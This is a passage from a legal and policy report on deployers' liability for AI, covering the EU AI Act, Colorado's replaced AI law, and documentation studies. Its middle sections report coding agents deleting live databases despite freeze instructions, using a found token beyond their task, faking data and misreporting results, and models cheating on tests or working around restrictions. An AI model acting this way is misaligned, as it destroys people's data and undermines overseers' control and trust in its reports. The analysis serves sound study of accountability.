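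In return, the supermarket would gain a right to information from the original provider. Since July 2026, that provider's duty to cooperate has expressly included telling the new provider about "known limitations and failure modes", supplying technical documentation and giving access for testing. The original provider can be fined for breaching this duty. But the duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. If a chatbot company puts this in its terms and the supermarket's recruiters ignore it, the supermarket will take on a provider's duties without any right to the chatbot company's help.

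An organisation can become the provider of an AI system without becoming the provider of the model inside it. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* refers to the Commission's July 2025 guidance on when a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model. Generally, this happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original training. A supermarket that fine-tunes a large model on a few thousand old job applications will use far less than that, but it could still become the provider of a high-risk hiring system.

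### AI literacy and the new dates

Article 4 covers every deployer, including one that uses only a customer service chatbot. From February 2025 it required providers and deployers to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, weakened this duty. Organisations must now take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The legislators thought the earlier duty was unsuitable for some organisations and burdensome for small ones.

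Under the amended article, deployers must still consider their employees' experience, the setting in which they will use the AI and the people it will affect. For recruiters who use AI to rank applicants, a one-hour film about AI in general would do little to meet this duty. A short lesson on what their tool measures, with examples of its mistakes, would meet it better and take no longer.

The Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules on high-risk systems, largely because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The main dates for deployers are now:

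- **2 February 2025:** the AI literacy duty, in its weaker form since 27 July 2026.
- **2 August 2025:** the duty of providers to document new general-purpose models.
- **2 December 2027:** the rules for Annex III systems, including hiring tools. The original date was 2 August 2026.
- **2 August 2028:** the rules for high-risk AI in regulated products.

The software company can therefore already demand information from the model's provider, but it does not have to pass any on to the supermarket for another year. According to the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, the Commission planned to issue guidelines in 2026 on deployers' duties and on responsibilities along the supply chain.

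The high-risk rules do not apply to a system that was on the market before the relevant date unless its design changes significantly afterwards. This exemption also covers later copies of the same system. If the software company sells its first copy in November 2027 and the design stays the same, a supermarket that buys another copy in 2029 has no right to Article 13 instructions. Lawyers could argue about whether replacing the language model inside the tool is a significant change of design. Older systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

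### Compensation under two EU directives

If the tool wrongly rejects an applicant, she can't get damages simply by showing that the supermarket broke Article 26. She needs a separate legal basis, usually in national law. In 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have helped her with the hardest part, proving that the supermarket's carelessness caused the rejection.

Under the proposed presumption, the applicant first had to prove that the deployer of a high-risk system was at fault because it had not used or monitored the system according to the instructions, had not suspended it when it should have, or had given it irrelevant data. If it was reasonably likely that the fault had influenced the system's output, and she proved that the output had harmed her, the court would presume that the fault had caused the output. The supermarket could then try to rebut the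 presumption, or avoid it by showing that she had reasonable access to enough evidence and expertise to prove the link herself.

Suppose the instructions required a recruiter to read every application that the tool scored between 40 and 60, and nobody did. An applicant who scored 52 could have used the presumption, but one who scored 12 would have struggled to, because the recruiter would not have read her application even if the supermarket had followed the instructions.

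In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. National courts can still treat a failure to follow instructions as evidence of carelessness, but no EU rule requires them to presume that the carelessness caused the harm.

The EU did adopt a new Product Liability Directive in 2024, which expressly includes software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for injury caused by a defective product, even if they took care, and for some damage to property and data. A person who has suffered only discrimination or financial loss cannot claim under it, so the withdrawal of the other proposal matters most to people like the rejected applicant.

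A deployer counts as a manufacturer under the new directive if it substantially modifies a product, outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies the product or puts it into service. Where product safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial if it both changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

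A private clinic might buy a chatbot for booking appointments, connect it to a drug database and let it advise patients on doses. Entering the clinic's opening hours is a harmless change because the vendor foresaw it. Dosage advice is a new purpose with a new hazard, so the clinic would probably be liable as a manufacturer if a patient were poisoned. It could escape liability by proving that the defect was in a part its changes had not affected. That would be difficult if the general-purpose model had always been bad at arithmetic but had never before been asked for a dose.

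For such a clinic, careful testing is no longer a defence in itself. The court asks whether the product was as safe as people were entitled to expect, not whether the clinic behaved reasonably. Testing is still worthwhile because a clinic that finds the arithmetic errors can leave out the dosage advice, which may prevent the injury.

### Colorado's duty of reasonable care

Colorado's 2024 act, SB 24-205, required deployers of high-risk AI systems to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". It covered systems that helped make important decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. The wording resembles that of negligence law, but the duty applied before anyone had suffered harm.

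The act also set out how deployers could show that they had taken care. They had to run a risk management programme, assess each system's effects at least once a year, check annually that it was not discriminating, and explain adverse decisions to the people concerned. If the attorney general sued a deployer that had met all these duties, the court had to presume that the deployer had used reasonable care.

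The attorney general could have rebutted this presumption with evidence that, for example, an employer had completed its annual assessment in January, received figures in March showing that the tool rejected older applicants far more often, and kept using it. An employer without the presumption could still have won by proving in some other way that it had taken reasonable care. The legislature did not let private claimants sue under the act, so the presumption would not have bound a court in an ordinary negligence case.

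The 2024 act excused deployers with fewer than 50 staff from the risk programme and the assessments, but only if they did not train the system on their own data and kept to the uses the developer had disclosed. A small deployer that used the system for another purpose would have had to meet the same requirements as a large one. This gave small deployers a reason to follow the developer's stated purpose, though following it was not the whole standard of care.

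Colorado's act never took effect. The state had already postponed it to 30 June 2026. On 27 April that year, a federal court blocked its enforcement while a legal challenge continued (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The law firm Lowenstein Sandler says the attorney general also confirmed that he would not enforce it that summer. On 14 May the governor signed a replacement. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*).

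### What the replacement keeps and how it divides fault

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about jobs, housing, credit, insurance, health care, education and public benefits. It keeps the requirement that developers give deployers documentation describing the tool's intended uses, known harmful uses, training data and known limitations, and how to monitor it and review its decisions. Developers must also notify deployers of material updates. The bill does not impose a general duty of care or require a risk programme or annual assessment.

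Unlike the EU's instructions for use, this documentation need not include any measure of accuracy. Colorado's statute does not require deployers to read it, though they will need some of it to answer questions from the public.

Deployers must tell people that they use such a tool. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to describe the tool's role in plain language and explain how to request further details, including the tool's name, its version and the kinds of personal data it used. Deployers must keep records for three years. A person can ask for a human review, which the deployer must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable".

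The rules on that review contain the act's only real requirement that somebody at the deployer understand the tool. The reviewer must be trained, must examine the underlying evidence rather than simply accept the tool's answer, and must have enough information to understand the tool's intended use, its material limitations and the main factors behind its output. An employer can't give a proper review without this information, but it could wait for the first complaint before looking for it.

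Many deployers fall outside these rules. Hospitals covered by federal health privacy law are exempt from most of them, except when they hire staff, and insurers that follow Colorado's insurance rules on algorithms count as complying. General-purpose chatbots are exempt if nobody markets, configures or intends them for important decisions and the provider's usage policy forbids such use. An employer that set one up to rank job applicants would probably lose the exemption. The chatbot's provider, which never offered it for hiring, would owe that employer no documentation. An employer in the EU can also find that the provider owes it no documentation.

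When a tool leads to unlawful discrimination, the court divides liability between the developer and the deployer according to each one's share of the fault. If it awards an applicant $100,000 and finds the employer 60% at fault, the employer pays $60,000 and the developer $40,000. The act does not make either of them pay the other's share, although existing law may. A developer pays nothing if the employer used the tool in a way the developer had not intended, documented, advertised or agreed to.

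Colorado's legislature also voided contract terms that make one company pay for the other's discrimination. Holland & Knight (2026) says this change calls for an immediate review of contracts with AI vendors. A developer can still rely on such a term if the deployer used the tool outside its purpose and the developer had supplied the required documentation. Developers therefore have a financial reason to write the documents, and deployers have one to heed them.

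Complying with the new act is no defence to a claim under any other law. Deployers have therefore lost both the duty of reasonable care and the presumption that they met it. They can expect to do less paperwork but to be less sure what would satisfy a court.

### Arguments about the repeal

The law firm Lathrop GPM reports that businesses objected to the 2024 act's broad risk management duties and impact assessments. An employer that bought a hiring tool could not see how it worked, yet had to assess its risks every year. Because the presumption also rewarded documentation, a large company that paid consultants for a thorough assessment that changed nothing would have had a stronger position in court than a small one that ran a good test but wrote little down. Discrimination in hiring was already illegal in Colorado, whatever tool the employer used.

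These arguments persuaded people in both parties. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* describes broad bipartisan support for the replacement, after legislators had spent two years trying to revise the original. xAI's lawsuit and President Trump's executive order against state AI laws added outside pressure, but that pressure is little evidence of whether the 2024 act was good.

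The main objection to the repeal is that nobody now has to look for discrimination before it happens, and rejected applicants will struggle to detect it themselves. Suppose 2,000 people apply to an employer, half of them over 40, and its tool shortlists 30% of the younger applicants and 18% of the older ones. The tool rejects 820 older people and 700 younger ones. Each receives a letter about the tool's role, but the letters don't include the two rates, and an older applicant will know that many younger people were rejected too. The employer could calculate the rates in an afternoon. The English judges in *Bridges* used similar reasoning when they required a police force to look for bias that nobody had yet alleged.

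Enforcement will probably be light. Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure rules, and until 2030 the office must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before suing. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take two-fifths of one employee's time.

The case against the annual assessments was fairly strong, especially for small employers, but the case against the duty of care itself was much weaker. Legislators could have dropped the compulsory programme and kept a sentence requiring reasonable care, leaving courts to decide that a large employer should compare its shortlisting rates and a small shop should at least read the vendor's warnings. Businesses already have an equally vague duty under negligence law, though they would have objected that this one was too vague to plan around.

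### One hiring tool outside its stated purpose

Suppose a vendor sells a tool that ranks applicants for call-centre jobs. Its documents, advertisements and contract limit it to those jobs. An employer uses it to choose warehouse supervisors. The tool gives extra points for recent customer service work, so it ranks many experienced older applicants too low.

Under Article 26 the employer is in breach from the first day, even if the tool turns out to work well. To show this, the applicant needs only the instructions and proof of how the employer used the tool. Whether the employer has also become a provider is less clear. The tool was already high-risk, so the rule about turning an ordinary system into a high-risk one does not apply. The employer may have become a provider by substantially modifying the tool if it rewrote the scoring criteria for supervisors, but probably not if it only uploaded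 different applications.

The AI Act defines a system's intended purpose partly by the provider's instructions, sales materials and statements. If the vendor had promised in its brochure to find "the best person for any role", the employer could argue that using the system to select supervisors was within its intended purpose, even though the instructions described a narrower use.

Under a standard of reasonable care, like Colorado's in 2024, an employer is judged on what it could have foreseen and what it did about it. The vendor's limit is strong but not conclusive evidence that the risk was foreseeable. A careful employer might first have run the tool on 400 past applications for supervisor jobs, half of them from people over 40. If the tool shortlisted 60 of the younger applicants and 36 of the older ones, a difference that large would arise by chance only about once in 200 such tests.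 The employer could then have removed the points for customer service, tested again on different applications and had a manager read the ones near the cut-off. It would still have broken the instructions, but it could plausibly claim to have taken reasonable care, which an employer that ran no test could not.

A deployer can also follow the instructions for use without taking reasonable care. Suppose a second employer uses the tool only for call-centre jobs, as directed, and notices after six months that the tool hardly ever shortlists anyone over 50. If the employer carries on, it ignores a known risk, which clearly falls short of reasonable care. Article 26 also requires more than following the instructions, because deployers must suspend a system that may be dangerous even when used as directed. But this duty relies on the deployer noticing the problem.

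Under Colorado's new act, the employer that used the tool to choose supervisors does not have to meet either test beforehand. It must send the required notices, and it alone is liable if a court finds discrimination, because the vendor never offered the tool for choosing supervisors. The mistake may come to light when the first rejected applicant asks for a human review, since the reviewer has to know what the tool is for.

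A test based on instructions is easier to apply and prove, but its fairness depends on who writes the instructions. A vendor worried about liability might require a recruiter to read every application in full. For 2,000 applications at six minutes each, that would take 200 hours, which is the work the employer bought the tool to avoid. Nearly every customer would break the rule, so breaking it would be weak evidence of carelessness. A court judging reasonable care could treat the instruction as unrealistic and ask what a sensible employer would have read instead. Under the withdrawn directive, the employer would have been treated as at fault from the start and had to argue about causation.

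## Coding agents that deleted data, and what system cards had disclosed

A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it edit files and run commands, sometimes on systems a business depends on. In July 2025, and again in April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of a company using it. The AI Act does not list writing software as a high-risk use, so a company that buys a coding agent has no right under the Act to instructions for use and has to rely on whatever its suppliers choose to publish. Before both deletions, the suppliers had published information that would have helped.

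### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, an online community for software entrepreneurs. In July 2025 he was building an application with Replit, whose agent writes software from descriptions in ordinary language, a practice called vibe coding. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) reports that Replit advertised itself as "The safest place for vibe coding" and promoted its tools to people who could not program. About a week into the project, the agent deleted his production database. According to Fortune (2025), it held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

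Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes, but only as an instruction to the agent, and he later wrote that Replit had no way to enforce a freeze. The agent could change live data while he was still developing the application because Replit did not yet separate live and test databases automatically. After the deletion, the agent generated a message incorrectly stating that the data could not be restored. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that also reverses database changes, and the rollback worked when Lemkin tried it.

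SaaStr was the deployer. Replit was an intermediary, because it had built its agent on another company's model, probably Anthropic's. Replit (2025) announced in May that Claude Sonnet 4 powered the agent, and Anthropic writes in a case study that Replit has used Claude since 2024, but neither company has confirmed which model was running on the day of the deletion.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". He announced automatic separation of live and test databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can discuss a plan but not change anything. These changes limit the damage an agent can do, but they don't make the model more likely to follow instructions.

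### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS is a small company whose software handles bookings and payments for car rental firms. Its founder described what happened on 24 April 2026 in a public post (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*). PocketOS was using the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic was the model's provider, Cursor the intermediary and PocketOS the deployer. A fourth company, Railway, stored the data.

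Crane wrote that the agent was doing a routine job in a test environment when it ran into a login problem. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume, apparently to fix the problem. The deletion took nine seconds. The volume held the company's live data, and Railway kept the recent backups on the same volume. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it also allowed data to be deleted. Railway's system did not require confirmation before deleting the volume.

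The next day, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that no longer had a record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct the bookings from payment records and emails. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* adds that the data was eventually recovered, and warns that some details come from the chatbot's own explanation, which may be unreliable. Crane also had a reason to stress his suppliers' mistakes rather than his own.

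Crane's post is nevertheless good evidence of what PocketOS could have found out. Railway's documentation stated that wiping a volume deletes its backups, though Crane complained that this was buried. A company that keeps other firms' bookings should know where its only recent backup is, and PocketOS's next one was three months old. It was harder to find out what the token could do, because Crane got no warning when he created it. But Railway's users had been asking for narrower tokens for years, so PocketOS would probably have discovered the problem if it had looked into it.

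PocketOS had also given the agent written safety rules, and Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands. Crane lists earlier failures of such protections, including one in December 2025, when an agent ignored an order to stop and a Cursor employee then acknowledged a critical bug. He published the list after his own loss, but he could have compiled most of it before. The Replit case was also nine months old by then, so a court that asks only whether the category of harm was foreseeable would have little difficulty finding that the deletion of a database was.

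### What a careful reader would have learned

Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, two months before Lemkin lost his data. It describes a test in which an automated auditor played the user in 414 conversations, with invented tools whose results the auditor could make up. Anthropic then searched the transcripts for surprising, high-impact actions that the model had taken without a direct prompt. It found 36 for Sonnet 4 (about 9%) and 58 for Opus 4 (14%).

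These figures don't measure how likely an agent is to do something drastic in a customer's project, because many of the conversations were designed to provoke bad behaviour, and Anthropic says the absolute values of its scores depend on a "largely-arbitrary" choice of instructions. A reader could still learn that the models sometimes took the initiative in ways their users did not expect. Anthropic also says Opus 4 had a milder habit of tidying up a whole piece of code when asked to make one change.

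Anthropic also gave the models programming tasks that it had secretly made impossible, for example by putting a mistake in one of the checks that the finished code had to pass. With no special instruction, Sonnet 4 cheated on 45% of the tasks, typically by writing code that passed the check without doing the job. When the prompt told it not to cheat and to report unreasonable tasks, the rate was 10%. The result shows that a clear instruction can greatly reduce unwanted behaviour without eliminating it. This is relevant to Lemkin's case because his only protection was an instruction to freeze, although the 10% rate does not carry over, since cheating on a programming task is different from deleting a database.

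Before release, Anthropic's employees had also noticed the models "lying about code output". Lemkin made much the same complaint about Replit's agent, which had invented data and misreported test results.

A programmer who read these pages would have had good reason to keep the agent away from live data. Lemkin might not have drawn that conclusion, and might not have known which model he was using. If reading the card would have changed anybody's behaviour, it was most likely Replit's, because Replit had chosen the model and could separate the databases for all its customers at once.

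The figures most relevant to the PocketOS case come from a test of destructive behaviour in coding work. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives a rate of 40–48% for Opus 4.6 and 18–25% for Mythos Preview. In this test, Anthropic wrote the beginning of the model's work for it, which can draw out behaviour that is much rarer in normal use. The summary also reports that Anthropic urged early users not to deploy Mythos Preview unmonitored. The Opus 4.6 figures appear in the card for a different model, so a deployer that reads only the card for its own model can miss later tests of that model.

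Some relevant information became public only after PocketOS lost its data. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. One involved an early version of Opus 4.6 in January 2026, but Anthropic discovered it in August and disclosed it in September, more than four months after the PocketOS loss. A customer making reasonable inquiries in April could not have learned of it, so the doctrine of constructive knowledge would not cover it.

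### How much of a system card is about ordinary business use

The card for Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 has about 120 pages. According to its table of contents, 37 are about the risk of catastrophes, such as help with making biological weapons, and 22 are about the welfare of Claude Opus 4. The three-page chapter on agentic safety covers malicious users and attackers who plant instructions for the model to find. About 15 pages, an eighth of the total, cover cheating and unrequested actions, and these would have been the most useful to SaaStr. A reader who started with the chapter on agents would have missed them. Later cards, such as the one for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, are much longer.

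Anthropic writes its system cards partly to explain why it considers a model safe enough to release under its own safety policy, so the cards give space to catastrophic risks.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, scores AI companies out of 100 for how much they disclose. In the 2025 edition the average was 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies were especially secretive about their training data, how people use their models after release, and the effects of that use. A deployer would particularly want to know the effects, because other customers' problems are the best guide to its own. The index doesn't measure how useful the disclosures are, so a company could score well with documents that few customers understand.

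### Tests under other conditions than the deployer's

Test results are a poor guide to how a model will behave if the deployer will use it differently from how it was tested. In the security tests where Claude broke into real systems, Anthropic had switched off safeguards that come with the released models, which is normal in such tests. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often a customer would see the same behaviour.

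A deployer can also have fewer protections than the public does. In November 2026 NPR reported on a test of seven chatbots in which a third of Claude's answers about voting logistics were wrong or out of date. Anthropic replied that some safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit behind the test said it got similar results on the website, so the interface may not explain the errors. But a business that builds its own chatbot normally uses the developer interface, so it should ask the provider which protections work there and which it has to supply itself.

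Even under the right conditions, an average score can hide how often a model is inconsistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture, with four versions of each question. The best five models got 96–98% right on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to answer all four versions correctly four times each. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 91.2% to 63.0%, although a few points of that drop came from refusals rather than wrong answers.

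Most of this fall occurs because the chance of at least one error grows with the number of answers. If a model is right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it has about an 85% chance of getting 16 answers in a row right (0.99¹⁶ ≈ 0.85). The 85% figure is closer to the experience of a business that relies on a model for thousands of decisions and needs it to be right every time.

Kelly and colleagues also found that roughly half of the shortfall came from questions a model always got wrong, and half from questions it got wrong only on some tries. A deployer can find the first kind of fault by running each test once, but has to repeat each test several times to find the second. A hospital that asks a model 200 questions once each could approve it even if it answers one of them dangerously one time in five.

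Reliability can also depend on the reasoning setting, which in many models controls how long the model reasons before it answers. Longer reasoning costs more money. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 67.6% on the consistency measure at its highest setting but 35.3% at a low one, whereas GPT-6 Astra's score fell by only 2.5 points. A deployer that reads results from the highest setting and then uses a lower one to save money may be running a much less reliable product than it expects.

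The researchers chose questions that some earlier model had failed and gave the tested models no tools. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers came from misreading images. The percentages therefore don't predict how often a coding agent or a claims assistant will fail.

### Warnings to informed professionals

Under American product liability law, a manufacturer must normally warn the people its product could hurt. Most states make an exception for prescription drugs, called the *learned intermediary* doctrine, which lets the manufacturer meet this duty by adequately warning the doctor. The patient can get the drug only through the doctor, who knows the patient's history and can weigh the risks. If the doctor ignores the warning, the patient has a claim against the doctor but usually not against the manufacturer for failing to warn. A Canadian court applied the same idea in *Hollis v Dow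 Corning*.

The *sophisticated user* doctrine applies when the person at risk already knows about the danger, or should know. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), a technician claimed he was injured by a poisonous gas that forms when air-conditioner refrigerant is heated. The Supreme Court of California held that the manufacturer did not have to warn him, because trained technicians could be expected to know about the gas, whether or not he did. The test resembles constructive knowledge, except that it is applied against the injured person.

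The same court dealt with supply chains in *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016). A supplier had sold asbestos to Johns-Manville, a large manufacturer that knew a great deal about the material, and a man who handled the finished pipes later became ill. The supplier argued that its customer was sophisticated enough to warn people. The court let the verdict against the supplier stand. To use this defence, a supplier has to show that it actually relied on its customer to pass on the warning and that doing so was reasonable.

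These doctrines deal with failure to warn. They do not generally protect a manufacturer whose product was badly designed.

### Whether a system card should shift responsibility to deployers

Suppose a rental firm that lost its bookings sued Anthropic. Anthropic might argue that it had described the model's tendency to act without being asked, and that Cursor and PocketOS were responsible for warning the firm. This argument has considerable merit. Anthropic did not know that the rental firm existed and had no way to contact it. PocketOS knew what the data was worth and decided where to keep its tokens. Accepting the argument would also give providers a reason to publish unflattering results. At present, a candid system card may help a claimant prove that the provider knew about a danger.

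But deployers are rarely like doctors. Doctors have years of training, and a drug's regulator-approved label states the dose, the known side effects and which patients should not take it. Nobody licenses the people who deploy language models. A small company that reads that a model took 36 surprising actions in 414 artificial conversations may not know what to do differently. The doctrine also assumes that a professional makes a decision about each patient, but an agent can delete a database before anyone at the company has made a decision.

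Marketing to the general public weakens the argument further. In *Perez v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1999), the Supreme Court of New Jersey refused to apply the learned intermediary doctrine in the usual way to a contraceptive that the manufacturer had advertised directly to patients. A company that tells the public they need no expertise to use its agent would have similar trouble arguing that its customers were experts.

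The comparison with doctors works better for Replit and Cursor, which employ engineers, choose the model and decide which protections to build around it. A provider can therefore reasonably expect them to read a system card. That would support letting the provider rely on a warning to the intermediary, as in *Webb*, but only if the warning is specific enough to act on. "The model may take unrequested actions" is too vague. It would be much more useful to state that the model sometimes uses login details it was not given for the task, and to advise keeping such details out of its reach. If the provider knows that few businesses read system cards, it can hardly claim to have relied on the cards to inform them.

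A good warning should not protect the provider from every claim. Only the provider can retrain the model, so a claimant should still be able to argue that the model was unreasonably dangerous, whatever the system card disclosed. The intermediary and the deployer would also keep their own duties. If Anthropic escaped liability because it had warned Cursor, PocketOS would still have to explain to its customers why the only recent backup was on the same volume as the data.

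### What US federal agencies must obtain

The US government has made documents of this kind a condition of buying a language model. In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets purchasing policy for federal agencies, issued memorandum M-26-04. It carries out an executive order from July 2025 that requires the language models agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their procedures. At a minimum, they must obtain:

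- the provider's acceptable use policy;
- a model card, system card or data card;
- guidance for the people who will use the model;
- a way for users to report bad outputs.

The memorandum lets agencies ask for more where they need it, including test results and information about changes that a reseller or other intermediary has made to the model. Information about those changes would help an agency that, like SaaStr, deals with an intermediary rather than the model's provider. OMB also told agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as the model's weights.

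The list is short enough for any private company to copy. But OMB wrote it to prevent political bias, and an agency could collect all four items without learning whether an agent might delete the agency's records. The memorandum also mainly covers what the seller hands over, and an agency that doesn't read the system card won't know what it discloses. For a negligence claim, the requirement matters mostly as evidence that asking for a system card is now an ordinary step for a large buyer.

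### Limiting what a model can reach

In October 2026, Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, proposed that companies design their systems on the assumption that any advanced model may fail them, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*. He argued that engineers could trace a fault in traditional software to a particular piece of code, but nobody can trace a model's behaviour to its training data or weights. A company should therefore treat a model like an employee with access to important systems, who may make mistakes or come under an attacker's influence. It should limit what the model can reach, record what it does, and make sure an authorised person can stop it mid-task. Nadella wrote that "we need to separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it," so these controls have to be outside the model.

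He added that a company remains responsible despite a provider's assurances. Microsoft sells security software, so it has an interest in this advice, but the two deletions support it. Lemkin and Crane had both relied on written instructions, which an agent can fail to follow. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. He wanted tokens that each work for only one purpose, backups stored elsewhere, and confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself.

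Anthropic knows more about Claude than any customer could learn from a system card, and it still restricts what Claude can reach. Its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data, or exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server. The company says that the cases it has found had minimal effects. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic nevertheless stopped giving models live web access in internal evaluations. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a separate program that detects when a model tries to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs and alerts a person.

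Limiting access also reduces the need to know how likely a failure is. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company gives an agent 26,000 tasks a year, that one task in 100,000 ends in the deletion of live data, and that each deletion costs $200,000. The expected loss is $52,000 a year. The company could not measure a rate that low in a trial, just as a hospital could not check the error rate that Pieces Technologies advertised. Separate backups and a token that cannot delete anything might cost $5,000 a year. If they prevent nearly all of the loss, under the Hand formula they are worth buying whenever the rate is higher than about one task in a million, so the company needs only a rough idea of the risk.

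A deployer still has to understand its own systems. Crane thought the token in the file could only manage web addresses, so he believed the agent had less access than it did. He lacked knowledge about Railway, not about Claude. A company could check by listing every login and token an agent might find and trying each one on a copy of the system to see what it permits. For a firm of PocketOS's size, this might take a day or two.

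Some tasks require dangerous access. For example, a hospital agent that arranges operations must be able to change the waiting list. Limiting access also does little when the harm comes from what the model tells people, as it would on an insurer's claims line.

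## Studies of who reads and uses model documentation

System cards and model cards help protect people only if deployers read them. Researchers know much more about what these documents contain than about who reads them, because anyone can examine a published document. Few researchers have tried to find out whether deployers open the documents, understand them or change decisions because of them, which requires the deployers' help.

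### What model cards leave out

Hugging Face is the largest public library of AI models. Anyone can upload a model, and the site displays the uploader's description under the heading "Model Card". *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the 74,970 models on the site in October 2022. Fewer than half (32,111) had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

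The researchers used a program to look for the standard sections in each card. About 74% of the cards had a section on training, but only 17% had one on limitations and 15% had one on evaluation. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39% of the cards covered limitations and 47% covered evaluation. Where cards had a section on uses, only 8% of those sections mentioned uses to avoid.

A keyword search cannot measure the quality of a section. In *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) read a smaller sample themselves, covering both commercial and free models, and scored it against the nine sections that Mitchell and colleagues had proposed. Most development teams had not written enough for an outsider to scrutinise the model before adopting it. The cards were especially weak on how the developers had collected their data and what the test statistics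 meant.

These figures are old, and Hugging Face had grown to more than 1.4 million models by March 2025, according to *Model Card Metadata Collection from Hugging Face*. But a more recent survey suggests the gaps remain. In April and May 2026, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues surveyed 50 people who publish models on the site for *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026). Only 22% said they fully document more than four-fifths of their models. Nearly two-thirds said time pressure often or always prevented them from doing so, while only about 13% said the same of worries about competitors.

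Anthropic and OpenAI publish far longer documents than most people who upload models to Hugging Face, but their test results can still be hard to interpret. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models, including commercial ones. In 96.5% of cases, the published information omitted at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the wording of the prompt. For 98.2% of model and test pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several had, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold about half the time. When a bank compares two models by their published scores, part of the difference may therefore come from how the tests were run.

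### What suppliers tell cities

The GovAI Coalition, a group of more than 600 American public bodies, publishes the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 questions for AI vendors. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) scored 39 completed forms and interviewed 19 people who fill in or use the forms.

The vendors were best at explaining what their products were for. They disclosed little or nothing about training data on 22 of the 39 forms and gave no performance results on 21, although 18 of those 21 named a way of measuring performance. One vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" without describing the test. A buyer can do very little with such a number, or with the hallucination rate that Pieces Technologies advertised to hospitals.

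The interviews help explain why. The coalition puts completed forms in a searchable public registry, so vendors treat them as advertisements and worry that competitors will read them. Many vendors had also built on another company's general-purpose model and did not have the information themselves. The coalition mainly checks whether a form is complete, not whether the answers are accurate.

The forms are therefore poor evidence of what a vendor would tell a serious customer in private, but better evidence of what a small city will learn if it downloads them and asks nothing more.

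### New York City's bias audits

New York City went further with Local Law 144. Since July 2023, the law has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check the tools' results every year for differences between the sexes and between racial groups. Employers must also post a summary of the audit results and notify candidates, as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains.

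For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students looked for these documents at 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices from 13. The share that had published an audit, under 5%, could understate compliance, because some of the employers may not have used a tool that the law covers. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that employers decide for themselves whether they are covered. The 18 audit reports would mean 45% compliance with the duty to publish if 40 of the employers used a covered tool, but only 9% if 200 did.

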